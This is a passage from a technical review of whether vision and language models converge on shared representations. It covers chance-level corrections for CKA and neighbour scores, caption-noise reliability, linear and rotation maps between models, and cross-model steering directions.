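In the worked example with the cat, dog, bus and train, each item has a single number in each space, so both participation ratios are 1 and the average CKA over the 24 possible orders of the text values is 1/3. Four items are too few to distinguish either score from chance, since 12 of the 24 orders give at least the observed CKA of 0.32 and 11 reach the observed neighbour score of 0.5.

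To see where width comes in, suppose that both models output random numbers, with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1. The variances add up to $d$. The participation ratio also needs the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of all squared entries of the covariance matrix. The $d$ diagonal entries are close to 1. The other entries, about $d^2$ of them, would be zero with unlimited data, but with $n$ items each has a squared size of about $1/n$. So the participation ratio is about $d^2/(d+d^2/n)$, and

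$$\text{average CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

Unrelated random vectors score close to $d/n$ when their width $d$ is much smaller than the number of items $n$. With 1,024 items, they score about 0.09 at a width of 100, 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192, the width of the largest LLaMA model.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this the width confounder and show that it also inflates the score of models whose representations are partly similar. If the true CKA of two models is 0.25 and the number of items stays fixed, the measured CKA rises towards 1 as the models get wider.

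For trained models, the chance level depends on how many dimensions they effectively use, as measured by the participation ratio. Two models that each use about 25 dimensions have a chance level of 25/1,023, or about 0.02, however wide they are. Width raises the chance level only if the variance spreads over the extra dimensions, which happens to some extent in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers that differed only in size, on the same 1,024 images, the score that shuffled pairs could reach rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

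The neighbour score expected by chance doesn't depend on the width of the representations. If $n$ items are paired at random, each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one space has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, so the average score is $k/(n-1)$. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is just under 0.01.

### The best of many layer pairs

Reporting the best score among all layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues did, favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of the 1,200 scores for the largest DINOv2 and BLOOM-7B1 would lie about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.6 for the highest of 144 scores from two 12-layer models. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with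 depth, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Deeper models are also usually wider, so their scores already have a higher chance level before the best one is picked.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by applying the whole procedure, including the search over layers, to shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct captions, and keep the highest.
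2. Shuffle the captions, using the same new order for every layer of the language model. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step at least 200 times.
4. Sort the 201 results, including the one from the correct captions. The 191st smallest is the threshold $\tau$, which shuffled data exceed about 5 percent of the time.
5. Rescale the observed score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

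$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. With a threshold of 0.02, it would only fall to 0.59.

Each shuffle has to repeat the search over layers. In a test with random numbers, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper models. Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable, so if a set contains several photographs of the same scene, the shuffles have to keep them together.

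### Neighbours keep the trend and CKA loses most of it

Gröger and colleagues applied null calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and model families as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they correlated the score with the quality of the language model.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
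| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual 100-nearest-neighbour score | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cycle-kNN (10 neighbours) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. The name refers to Aristotle, Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

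The table concerns whether agreement rises with language model quality, not whether the models agree at all. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Better language models did not have clearly higher CKA once the effects of width and depth were removed. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but no correlation remains with debiased CKA.

Shi and colleagues think that calibration may have removed a real trend. The threshold comes from the highest shuffled score, which probably comes from the layers that use the most dimensions, while the highest observed score may come from different layers. If larger models have a few layers that use very many dimensions, the method subtracts too much from their scores. In the original LLaMA family, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues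 could predict this drop from features of the individual models alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall layouts converge.

Bangachev and colleagues object on other grounds, arguing that wide models really are more alike. They argue that a wider space has more room for the directions that represent single attributes, so these directions overlap less and the similarities between items reflect shared attributes more cleanly. In 30 models, the attribute directions did overlap less in wider spaces. Random vectors get closer to right angles with one another as the space widens, but the models' raw vectors did not. This is a good argument against treating trained models' vectors as random. It is a weaker objection to null calibration, which shuffles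 the models' own vectors and assumes nothing about how they are distributed.

Their account also suggests why neighbours could agree when the layout doesn't. Two items become neighbours if they share many attributes, and models may encode the same attributes for each item but weight them differently. The different weights stretch or shrink the distances between items but leave most neighbours the same.

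Gröger and colleagues also claim that models disagree even on the distances between close neighbours. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow kernel ($\sigma=0.1$) no longer differed from chance for most model pairs. This is weak evidence, because a kernel that narrow registers almost nothing. On the same 1,024 image-caption pairs, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. For unit vectors with that cosine, the kernel value is $e^{-20}$, about two billionths. Practically every off-diagonal entry is therefore zero in both kernel matrices, so shuffling can't make a difference. At $\sigma=0.5$, where two images with that cosine get a value of about 0.45, the agreement was significant.

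### From a thousand images to 15 million

In a gallery (the set that supplies the neighbours) of 1,024 varied Wikipedia images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. A photograph of a sports car may have a tractor among its neighbours because the gallery has few other vehicles. Two models can then both count the tractor as a neighbour while organising cars quite differently.

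To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 images and captions as queries and added more and more items to the gallery, first a million from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They removed near-identical images and repeated captions beforehand, since these would make agreement trivial. (The caption "coat of arms" alone occurred 2,716 times.)

The mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed.

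Neighbour lists become harder to match as a gallery grows, so the drop would mean little if every pair of models showed it to the same degree. Scores fell much less between models that take the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, two sizes of DINOv2, and DINOv2 with CLIP's image encoder all stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Their scores at most halved, while the image-text score for the single nearest neighbour fell fiftyfold.

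With a million items, both models find much closer matches than before, which may be why they agree less. In OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.50 to 0.76. For a picture of a car, the vision model may now find a car in the same pose, and the language model may find a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible even though the cars are different.

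Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The drop remained when they chose the best layers again for each gallery size, and when they used larger models, other language model families or other image encoders. They also had Gemini write new captions, about 480 words long on average, for the million Wikipedia images. The longer captions gave higher scores at every gallery size, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

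### Why "local" agreement can be coarse

When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1 percent of the gallery, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew. For a gallery of a million items, that means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbours. So vision and language models agree about equally well on the closest 1 percent at any gallery size.

Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are also about 1 percent, so Koepke and colleagues call the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found coarse, even though the measure is local in the sense that it only uses neighbours. In a very large collection, the closest 1 percent holds thousands of items, enough for a whole category such as cars or churches. A more local comparison would test whether the models agree on which cars are most alike, and at that scale the agreement almost vanishes.

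The trend with language model quality depends on scale in the same way. It is clear with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, disappears with 10 among a million, and returns with 10,000 among a million.

Shi and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from similar results. They prove that enlarging the gallery while keeping $k$ fixed compares two models at ever shorter distances, so at least part of the drop comes from the change of scale. They too found that scores stayed close to stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the gallery. The two groups agree on nearly all the facts but disagree on whether the drop counts against convergence, which depends on the claim being tested. Two identical representations would agree at every scale, so the drop is evidence against the strong claim that models are arriving at one representation, but not against the weaker claim that they share a set of broad categories.

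### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that agreement would keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer. They fitted a straight line to the older models that used each model's benchmark result to predict its neighbour score with DINOv2, then checked how well the line predicted the newer models' scores. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that guessing the newer models' average score every time would have worked better.

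| Benchmark | $R^2$, older models | $R^2$, newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to next-token prediction but doesn't hold on the other four. Chat and reasoning training can't be the reason, since newer models without that training also depart from the trend on those four. With calibrated CKA and calibrated RSA instead of neighbour overlap, the trend doesn't hold on any of the six benchmarks.

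Negative $R^2$ values of this size can overstate the prediction error, because even a small error makes $R^2$ strongly negative if the newer models all have similar scores. But smooth curves through all 55 models, which don't assume a straight line, also flattened out for the newer models under CKA and RSA.

The captions are probably part of the reason. On DOCCI's detailed captions, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between agreement and MMLU accuracy across older and newer models, and null calibration didn't change it. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, the correlation was only 0.26 and not significant. These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, because a curve that rises and then flattens has a positive correlation overall and still falls below a line drawn through its early part. Koepke and colleagues also used only DINOv2 on the image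 side, in four sizes, and a better image encoder might let the agreement rise again.

### How much richer captions help

If vision and language models disagree only because captions leave things out, longer captions should remove the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe the ImageNet validation images at several lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They then used calibrated scores to compare DINOv2 with 12 language models at each length.

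Agreement between vision and language models rose with word count until somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then stopped rising. The agreement between two vision models serves as a ceiling. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of that ceiling by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by RSA.

CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions explains the difference. Koepke and colleagues reduced DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA to their top few directions and recomputed RSA and CKA. RSA was highest, at 0.75, with three directions in each space, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. CKA changed by only 0.01, because the top three directions accounted for 80 percent of CKA's weight, despite holding less than a third of the variance.

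Two vision models agree on the remaining directions, and so do two language models, so these directions aren't noise. Each kind of model arranges the finer structure consistently but in its own way. Herbst and colleagues found that the neighbour score needs about 100 dimensions, which is compatible with this result because picking out each image's ten nearest neighbours takes more directions than sorting images into broad groups.

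The disagreement doesn't seem to be only in the fine detail. Within a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, agreement on the order of the distances reached 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling, compared with 51 to 58 percent for all images together. The ceiling may be lower within a class, since vision models also agree less on such similar images, and this could explain some of the difference.

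Richer captions raised scores on the Wikipedia images too. CKA rose from 0.66 with the shortest Gemini captions to 0.82 with the longest, and RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64. The original Wikipedia captions scored lower than even the shortest Gemini captions. They also reduced the agreement between two language models from different families from above 0.9 to 0.75, so the captions themselves must be part of the problem. Both Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues used those captions, which limited how much agreement they could find.

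### Separating caption noise from disagreement

Even a good caption reflects one person's choice of what to mention. Kutlu treats this choice as measurement error, so a language model's vector for a caption is the sum of a part shared by all captions of the scene and a part specific to that caption. Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of the shared part across scenes, and $W$ the average covariance matrix of the caption-specific part. Averaging the vectors of $r$ captions of a scene leaves $B$ unchanged and shrinks $W$ to $W/r$.

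The caption-specific part has nothing to do with the image, so it doesn't affect the numerator of CKA. It only makes the denominator larger. The observed score is therefore a product:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\text{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}},\qquad A(r)=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}$$

$\text{CKA}^{*}$ is the corrected alignment, the score after averaging infinitely many captions. $A$ is the reliability, which is 1 if every caption of a scene gets the same vector and lower if the vectors vary. Kutlu estimates $B$ from pairs of different captions of the same scene, which share only the common part. On COCO, the image side has a reliability of 1 because every encoder receives the same file.

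These results compare the largest DINOv2 with the sentence encoder MiniLM-L6 and three next-token models. For the video clips, the raw score is also slightly lower because different frames of a clip give slightly different image vectors.

| Language model | COCO: raw | Reliability | Corrected | Video: raw | Reliability | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
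| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

The correction removes MiniLM-L6's lead, which came from its high reliability. MiniLM-L6 falls behind Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on the video clips and is roughly level with them on COCO. Qwen2.5-7B improves the most on COCO, from just over half of MiniLM-L6's score to almost the same score. BLOOM still trails, partly because the comparison used its last layer. On the images that Kutlu had set aside for choosing layers, BLOOM's corrected score was 0.556 at that layer and 0.650 at layer 26.

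The correction also changes how agreement varies with model size. In the Pythia family, the raw score on COCO fell from 0.438 for the smallest model to 0.407 for the largest because reliability fell from 0.669 to 0.606. The corrected score rose slightly, from 0.655 to 0.672, so the raw decline is not evidence against convergence. Larger Pythia models seem to be more sensitive to wording. On the video clips, the corrected score stayed flat. In the BLOOM family, the raw score on COCO rose with size, and about two thirds of that rise came from reliability. Raw scores can therefore rise or fall with size even when the models' agreement about the scenes does not change.

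Kutlu tested the method by using two captions per clip to predict the score that averaging 6, 12 or 18 other captions would give. The predictions were off by at most 0.004 on average. A similar test on COCO, which used different images for the prediction and the check, did not reach the precision Kutlu had required in advance, so the corrected values for COCO are less certain. The correction also fails when reliability is close to zero. At layer 5 of the smallest Pythia model, for example, it turns a raw score of 0.004 into a meaningless 0.919.

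### Caption noise and the other two tests

Kutlu's scores avoid the problems with width and depth because they use the debiased version of CKA, whose chance level is zero, and layers chosen on a separate set of images. So the corrected score of 0.672 between DINOv2 and Pythia-6.9B is real agreement. It is almost as high as DINOv2's best score with an image encoder from another family (0.679). On the video clips the gap was much larger (0.546 against 0.684). But CKA mostly reflects a few broad directions, so even a score at the ceiling wouldn't show that the models agree on detail.

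Caption noise also affects the comparison with same-modality pairs. When two language models receive the same caption, their inputs match in wording as well as in the scene described. Across 120 pairs of language models on COCO, the median CKA was 0.574 when both were given the same caption and 0.193 when they were given different captions of the same image. A vision model and a language model never receive the same input. The high scores that two OpenLLaMA models kept in large galleries are therefore not a fair standard for image-text pairs, and some of the contrast that Koepke and colleagues found comes from the shared captions. The contrast with pairs of vision models has a similar weakness, because both models receive the same photograph, including details that no caption mentions.

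Averaging captions also raises the neighbour score. For DINOv2 and Pythia-6.9B, the overlap on COCO rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five, and the overlap on the video clips rose from 0.038 with one caption to 0.154 with 20. Ten neighbours are about 0.3 percent of the COCO images and 0.2 percent of the clips, so these gains show that some of the agreement that seems to be missing at finer scales is hidden by noise in single captions.

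Extra captions can also lower the neighbour score if they are added as separate items. When Koepke and colleagues paired each image with up to 11 captions, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.008, because a caption's nearest neighbours were now other captions of the same image, and these had no counterparts in the image space. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. The drop in the neighbour score is an artefact of the measure, and Koepke and colleagues treat it as one.

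### What survives of the original claim

The hypothesis holds up only for coarse structure. Image encoders and language models agree on which broad group an item belongs to far more than expected by chance. This agreement remains after null calibration and with a gallery of millions of items, and it is stronger after correcting for caption noise.

The evidence that agreement grows as models improve is weaker. At the coarse scale, the neighbour score still rises with language model quality after calibration. But on Wikipedia captions the rise levels off for newer models, and Kutlu's corrected scores rise with model size in only some families. The DOCCI results are the best evidence that the rise continues, but nobody has yet repeated that test with several captions per image.

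The strongest claim, that models are converging on a single representation, has little support. It would require agreement on fine detail, where image-text pairs do worst. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because no study has combined a gallery of millions with averaged captions. Kutlu's results suggest that agreement would not fall as far as 0.008 in such a test, but it seems unlikely to match the agreement between two vision models.

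## Translating one model's representation into another's

The scores so far compare distances inside one space with distances inside another. Another test is to fit a map between the two spaces on some items, then check where it sends new ones. If a map fitted on pictures and captions of dogs, chairs and bridges also sends a photograph of a lighthouse close to its caption, the two models must share some structure beyond the items used for fitting.

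### What each kind of map can show

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two models' tables of vectors for the same items, with one row per item and the mean subtracted. A least-squares map is the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary linear regression. A positive $\lambda$ gives ridge regression, which keeps the weights small. With more dimensions than items, a linear map can fit any pairing, so only its performance on new items is a meaningful test.

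Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection, as in Procrustes distance. The best one has an exact formula:

$$Q=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where}\quad X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The second equation is the singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$.

Relative representations, introduced by Moschella and colleagues, need no fitted map. They describe each item by its similarity to a fixed list of anchors:

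$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\dots,\cos(x,a_m)\big)$$

The anchors for an image are $m$ images, and the anchors for a caption are the captions of those same images, so the two lists of $m$ numbers can be compared directly.

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's vectors. It runs an input through the first layers of one network, passes the result through a small trained layer, and feeds that into the remaining layers of the other network. The score is how well the combined network does its task.

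A flexible map can succeed even when two models arrange the items differently. Take the earlier example of cups and cars, with two models that encode only shape and colour:

| Item | Model A (shape, colour) | Model B (shape, colour) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cup | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Blue cup | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Red car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue car | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

A linear map that halves the shape values and doubles the colour values turns A's vectors into B's exactly, but the red cup's nearest neighbour is the blue cup in A and the red car in B. No rotation can turn A's vectors into B's exactly, and the best one reaches a match of 0.8 out of 1.

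If a rotation maps model A's vectors exactly onto model B's, the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. A perfect linear map shows only that B's vectors can be computed linearly from A's. Successful stitching is weaker evidence about arrangement, because the later layers may ignore or correct many errors. Relative representations succeed if the similarities to the anchors match across the two models.

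How researchers test a map also matters. In the example, A's vector for the red cup is closer to B's vector for the red cup than to any other vector in B, even with no map applied. A test that checks only whether the nearest item is the right one would give a perfect score, although the items have different neighbours in A and B.

### Image vectors as input to a language model

An early test of this kind on a GPT-style model used stitching. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used captioned images to train a single linear map from an image encoder to the input of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They left both models unchanged. The mapped vectors took the place of word vectors at the start of the text, and GPT-J continued with a caption.

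The three encoders were trained with different amounts of language. CLIP learned from captions, NF-ResNet-50 from ImageNet's category labels, and BEIT from images alone, by predicting hidden patches. The caption score below measures overlap with human-written captions for images in the NoCaps collection. The last column shows how often the caption named the right animal in photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

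| Image encoder | Caption score | Animals named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 28.5 | 43% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned on category labels | 45.3 | – |

Encoders trained with more language conveyed categories better. Fine-tuning BEIT on labels alone raised its caption score from 18.9 to 45.3 without changing its architecture, which is the best evidence that language is the reason.

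BEIT's vectors still carried some coarse information about the image. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as close to the right one in a standard taxonomy as the wrong animals named with CLIP were. But this information didn't help GPT-J answer questions about images. After four worked examples, it answered 31.7 percent correctly with BEIT's vectors and 37.0 percent with no image.

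BEIT's poor results may be due to its vectors rather than the map, since classifiers trained directly on those vectors also did worse on fine categories than classifiers trained on CLIP's or NF-ResNet's. BEIT is also older than DINOv2, so its 13 percent isn't an estimate of what DINOv2 would achieve.

### From pictures of a concept to its word

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used a stricter test, in which the map between the two models had to be a rotation. For each concept, they averaged an image encoder's vectors over many pictures and a language model's vectors over many Wikipedia sentences containing the word. They fitted the rotation on 70 percent of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 words and phrases as possible answers.

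The best pair was ResNet-152, an image classifier, and OPT-30B, a next-token model. For 64.1 percent of the new concepts, a correct word was among the 100 nearest to the rotated image vector. A correct word was among the nearest ten for about a third, and was the nearest for about one in 20. With each of three baselines, including one with shuffled words, a correct word was among the nearest 100 for less than 1 percent of the concepts.

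A hundred words cover a fairly broad region of meaning. The words nearest the rotated vector for a carabiner included "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver". The rotation often places a vector near words for the right kind of thing, which fits the coarse agreement in similarity scores.

Larger language models did better in every family. Among the image encoders, a masked autoencoder trained without labels still reached about 56 percent with OPT-30B, so labels helped but weren't necessary. With ResNet-152 and OPT-30B, the figure fell from 57.2 percent for words with one meaning to 25.4 percent for words with four or more. Part of this drop comes from the method, because averaging over sentences mixes the meanings of an ambiguous word into one vector.

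Li and colleagues see the result as evidence against Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a model trained on text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs would be unable to connect words with what the photographs show. But the rotation depends on labelled pairs. About 300 were enough for it to do far better than the baselines, but every method Li and colleagues tried without labelled pairs failed.

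### Matching without any pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did succeed without pairs, for small sets of classes. They averaged the image vectors of each class and the text vectors of several descriptions of it. They then looked for the assignment $\pi$ of names to image classes that makes the distances agree best, for instance by minimising

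$$\sum_{i,j}\left(D^{\text{image}}_{ij}-D^{\text{text}}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between classes $i$ and $j$. If cats are close to dogs and far from aeroplanes in both spaces, the correct assignment should have a low cost.

Ten image classes can be matched to ten class names in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. With sentence encoders representing the names and DINOv2 representing the images, matching accuracy was 80 percent on CIFAR-10 and 100 percent on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. Random matching would average 10 percent. DINOv2 models did better on average than models trained with labels or captions.

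An assignment with a fairly low cost isn't enough. In one test with ten classes, the best assignment was completely correct, while a faster approximate search that maximises CKA matched only 18.5 percent of the classes. (Maniparambil and colleagues' caption matching avoided this difficulty by starting from 320 known pairs.)

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues chose classes from ImageNet and CIFAR-100 for which the distances between classes already agreed well across images and text. Accuracy was high for many sets of fewer than 40 classes and declined for larger ones. On CIFAR-100 it fell faster for DINOv2 than for CLIP, perhaps because DINOv2 arranges broad categories much as language does but fine ones less so. These larger tests show that suitable sets exist, but they aren't fully blind, because choosing the classes this way requires knowing their correct names.

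Schnaus and colleagues also built a classifier that grouped images without using labels. An algorithm sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters by their DINOv2 vectors, and the matching method gave each cluster a name. The name was correct for 51.1 percent of the images with one sentence encoder and 37.3 percent with another. All the text vectors came from sentence encoders or CLIP, so it's still unknown whether blind matching works with an ordinary next-token model.

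### Joining frozen encoders

Small networks trained on millions of image-text pairs can turn DINOv2 and a sentence encoder into a system much like CLIP. *Harnessing Frozen Unimodal Encoders for Flexible Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes one such system, made by training only small projectors on top of the two frozen encoders with CLIP's loss and 20 million pairs.

| System | Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Right caption ranked first (COCO) |
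| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1, with projectors | 20 million | 76.3% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 75.3% | 56.3% |
| CLIP trained from scratch on the smaller set | 20 million | 50.3% | 36.1% |

The systems classify ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with the names of the classes. The frozen encoders evidently already contained most of what the combined system needs. However, CLIP contributed indirectly to the result, because the researchers used its vectors to select training pairs. CLIP also still scored higher on car models (77.3 to 73.9 percent) and aircraft (36.1 to 28.1 percent).

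The projectors can change distances in both spaces, so this success doesn't show that the original arrangements agreed. But similar arrangements seem to make encoders easier to join. Across pairs of encoders, CKA measured before training correlated at 0.92 with how well the joined pair later found captions for images. Among 14 text encoders joined to DINOv2, CKA was a much better guide than the encoders' own performance at searching text (0.81 against 0.13).

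Replacing the sentence encoder with a multilingual one let the system find images from captions in other languages, although the projectors had been trained only on English. The system averaged 56.1 percent over ten languages, compared with 10.7 percent for OpenAI's CLIP. The projector works for a Japanese caption because the multilingual encoder already places the caption near its English translation.

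Next-token models are harder to connect to DINOv2, but part of the difficulty comes from the method used to connect them. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) and the earlier method FreezeAlign both train light projection layers. *ReLATE* (2026) builds on relative representations, but learns the reference points in each space. The table gives each method's average score for finding images and captions, with RoBERTa-Large or the next-token model Qwen2.5-0.5B as the text model.

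| Method | RoBERTa-Large | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreezeAlign | 47.0% | 19.6% |
| STRUCTURE | 44.7% | 21.8% |
| ReLATE | 59.3% | 53.2% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. Qwen's vectors must contain much more information about the captions than the first two methods could extract.

*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) describes a looser connection, which keeps DINOv2 frozen but trains two new transformer layers on top of it and an entire text encoder on captioned images. Siméoni and colleagues used the same approach for DINOv3. Because the text encoder is trained from scratch to fit the image vectors, its success shows what DINOv2's vectors contain, but not how a separately trained language model arranges concepts.

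### One rotation for both images and text

Two models, each trained independently on images and captions, may produce representations that differ by little more than a rotation. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with an open reproduction of CLIP and with two other contrastive models, SigLIP and FLAVA. For each pair, a rotation fitted only on image vectors raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9.

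The same rotation also aligned the text vectors. This wasn't guaranteed, because the modality gap puts images and captions in different regions, and many maps could agree on the images but differ on the text.

CLIP's loss offers an explanation. It depends only on the products of image vectors and text vectors, and Gupta and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions about the training data, the best possible models agree on these products up to a constant. Let $f$ and $g$ be one model's image and text vectors, and $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ the other's, with the same width. If the products agree for enough varied pairs, then there is a matrix $A$ with

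$$\tilde f=Af,\qquad \tilde g=(A^{-1})^{\top}g$$

If $A$ stretches the image vectors in some direction, the text map must shrink the text vectors to compensate. But all the vectors have length one, so $A$ cannot stretch them if the images are varied enough. $A$ is then a rotation, which means $(A^{-1})^{\top}=A$, so images and text need the same map.

The experiments fit this account. An unconstrained linear map and a small neural network both matched the image vectors they were trained on more closely than the rotation did, but they generalized less well to text. A rotation fitted on pictures of only 10 to 15 pet breeds worked well on the other breeds, and one fitted on pets also worked on a collection of everyday objects.

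To get high cosines for text, Gupta and colleagues also shifted the text vectors by their own average, so they used some information from text. Leaving out the shifts hardly changed how often the right class name was nearest. The tests mostly concern classification, so they don't show that finer distinctions between captions carry over. All these models learned to match images with captions, so the result doesn't extend to DINOv2 and a GPT-style model.

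### Giving each word a direction by its effect

All of these maps translate the vectors that models produce for particular inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares the effects of changing those vectors. For every word, it finds the direction in a hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

They use a method called the Jacobian lens, developed by Gurnee and colleagues. A language model scores a word $t$ by multiplying its last hidden vector with a vector $u_t$ that belongs to the word (leaving aside a normalisation). Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activations at layer $\ell$. The matrix of derivatives $J_\ell$ describes how much the last hidden vector changes, so the score changes by about

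$$u_t^{\top}J_\ell\,\delta=v_t\cdot\delta,\qquad v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

A change along $v_t$ raises the score more than any other change of the same size. The effect differs from sentence to sentence, so Murphy and Brostow average $J_\ell$ over positions in 256 Wikipedia passages. They also include the effect on later positions. This gives one direction per word, and they call the set of directions the model's J-space.

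They first compared 23 language models from five families, using 1,456 words. In late layers, the debiased CKA between models from different families averaged 0.78. The vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64, and directions computed through layers with random weights gave 0.57. Much of the agreement is therefore already present in the output vectors, and the trained layers add to it.

### Steering one model with another's directions

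To test whether these directions have the same effect in another model, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models' J-spaces on 6,000 words. They then rotated the directions for 300 new words into the second model and steered it by adding them to its activations. Raising the probability of "dog" also changes the probabilities of other words, and should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They compared these side effects with those of steering with the second model's own direction for the same word.

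In middle layers, the side effects of the rotated directions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the model's own directions, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map. In late layers, the correlations were 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the linear map. The rotation retains 92 percent of the steering in the sense that its correlation is 92 percent of the linear map's in both cases. In late layers, the rotation was as effective as the linear map at raising the intended word.

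Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale along the models' axes. Adjusting each model's scales separately before rotating brought the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77. Ordinary activation vectors could also be translated between language models, with correlations of 0.81 using a rotation and 0.89 using a linear map. Between language models, then, the new method adds evidence about cause and effect more than it improves the translation.

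The table compares steering in three other kinds of model. Qwen3-VL is a language model that also reads images, and SDXL generates images from text. For the image classifiers, the figures are the rise in the target's score relative to the alternatives. A rise of 3.1 multiplies the target's odds by about 22.

| Steered model | Source of the direction | Rotation | Best linear map | Model's own direction |
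| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (names the new object) | Language model | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL (draws the new object) | Language model | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifier (rise in score) | Language model | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
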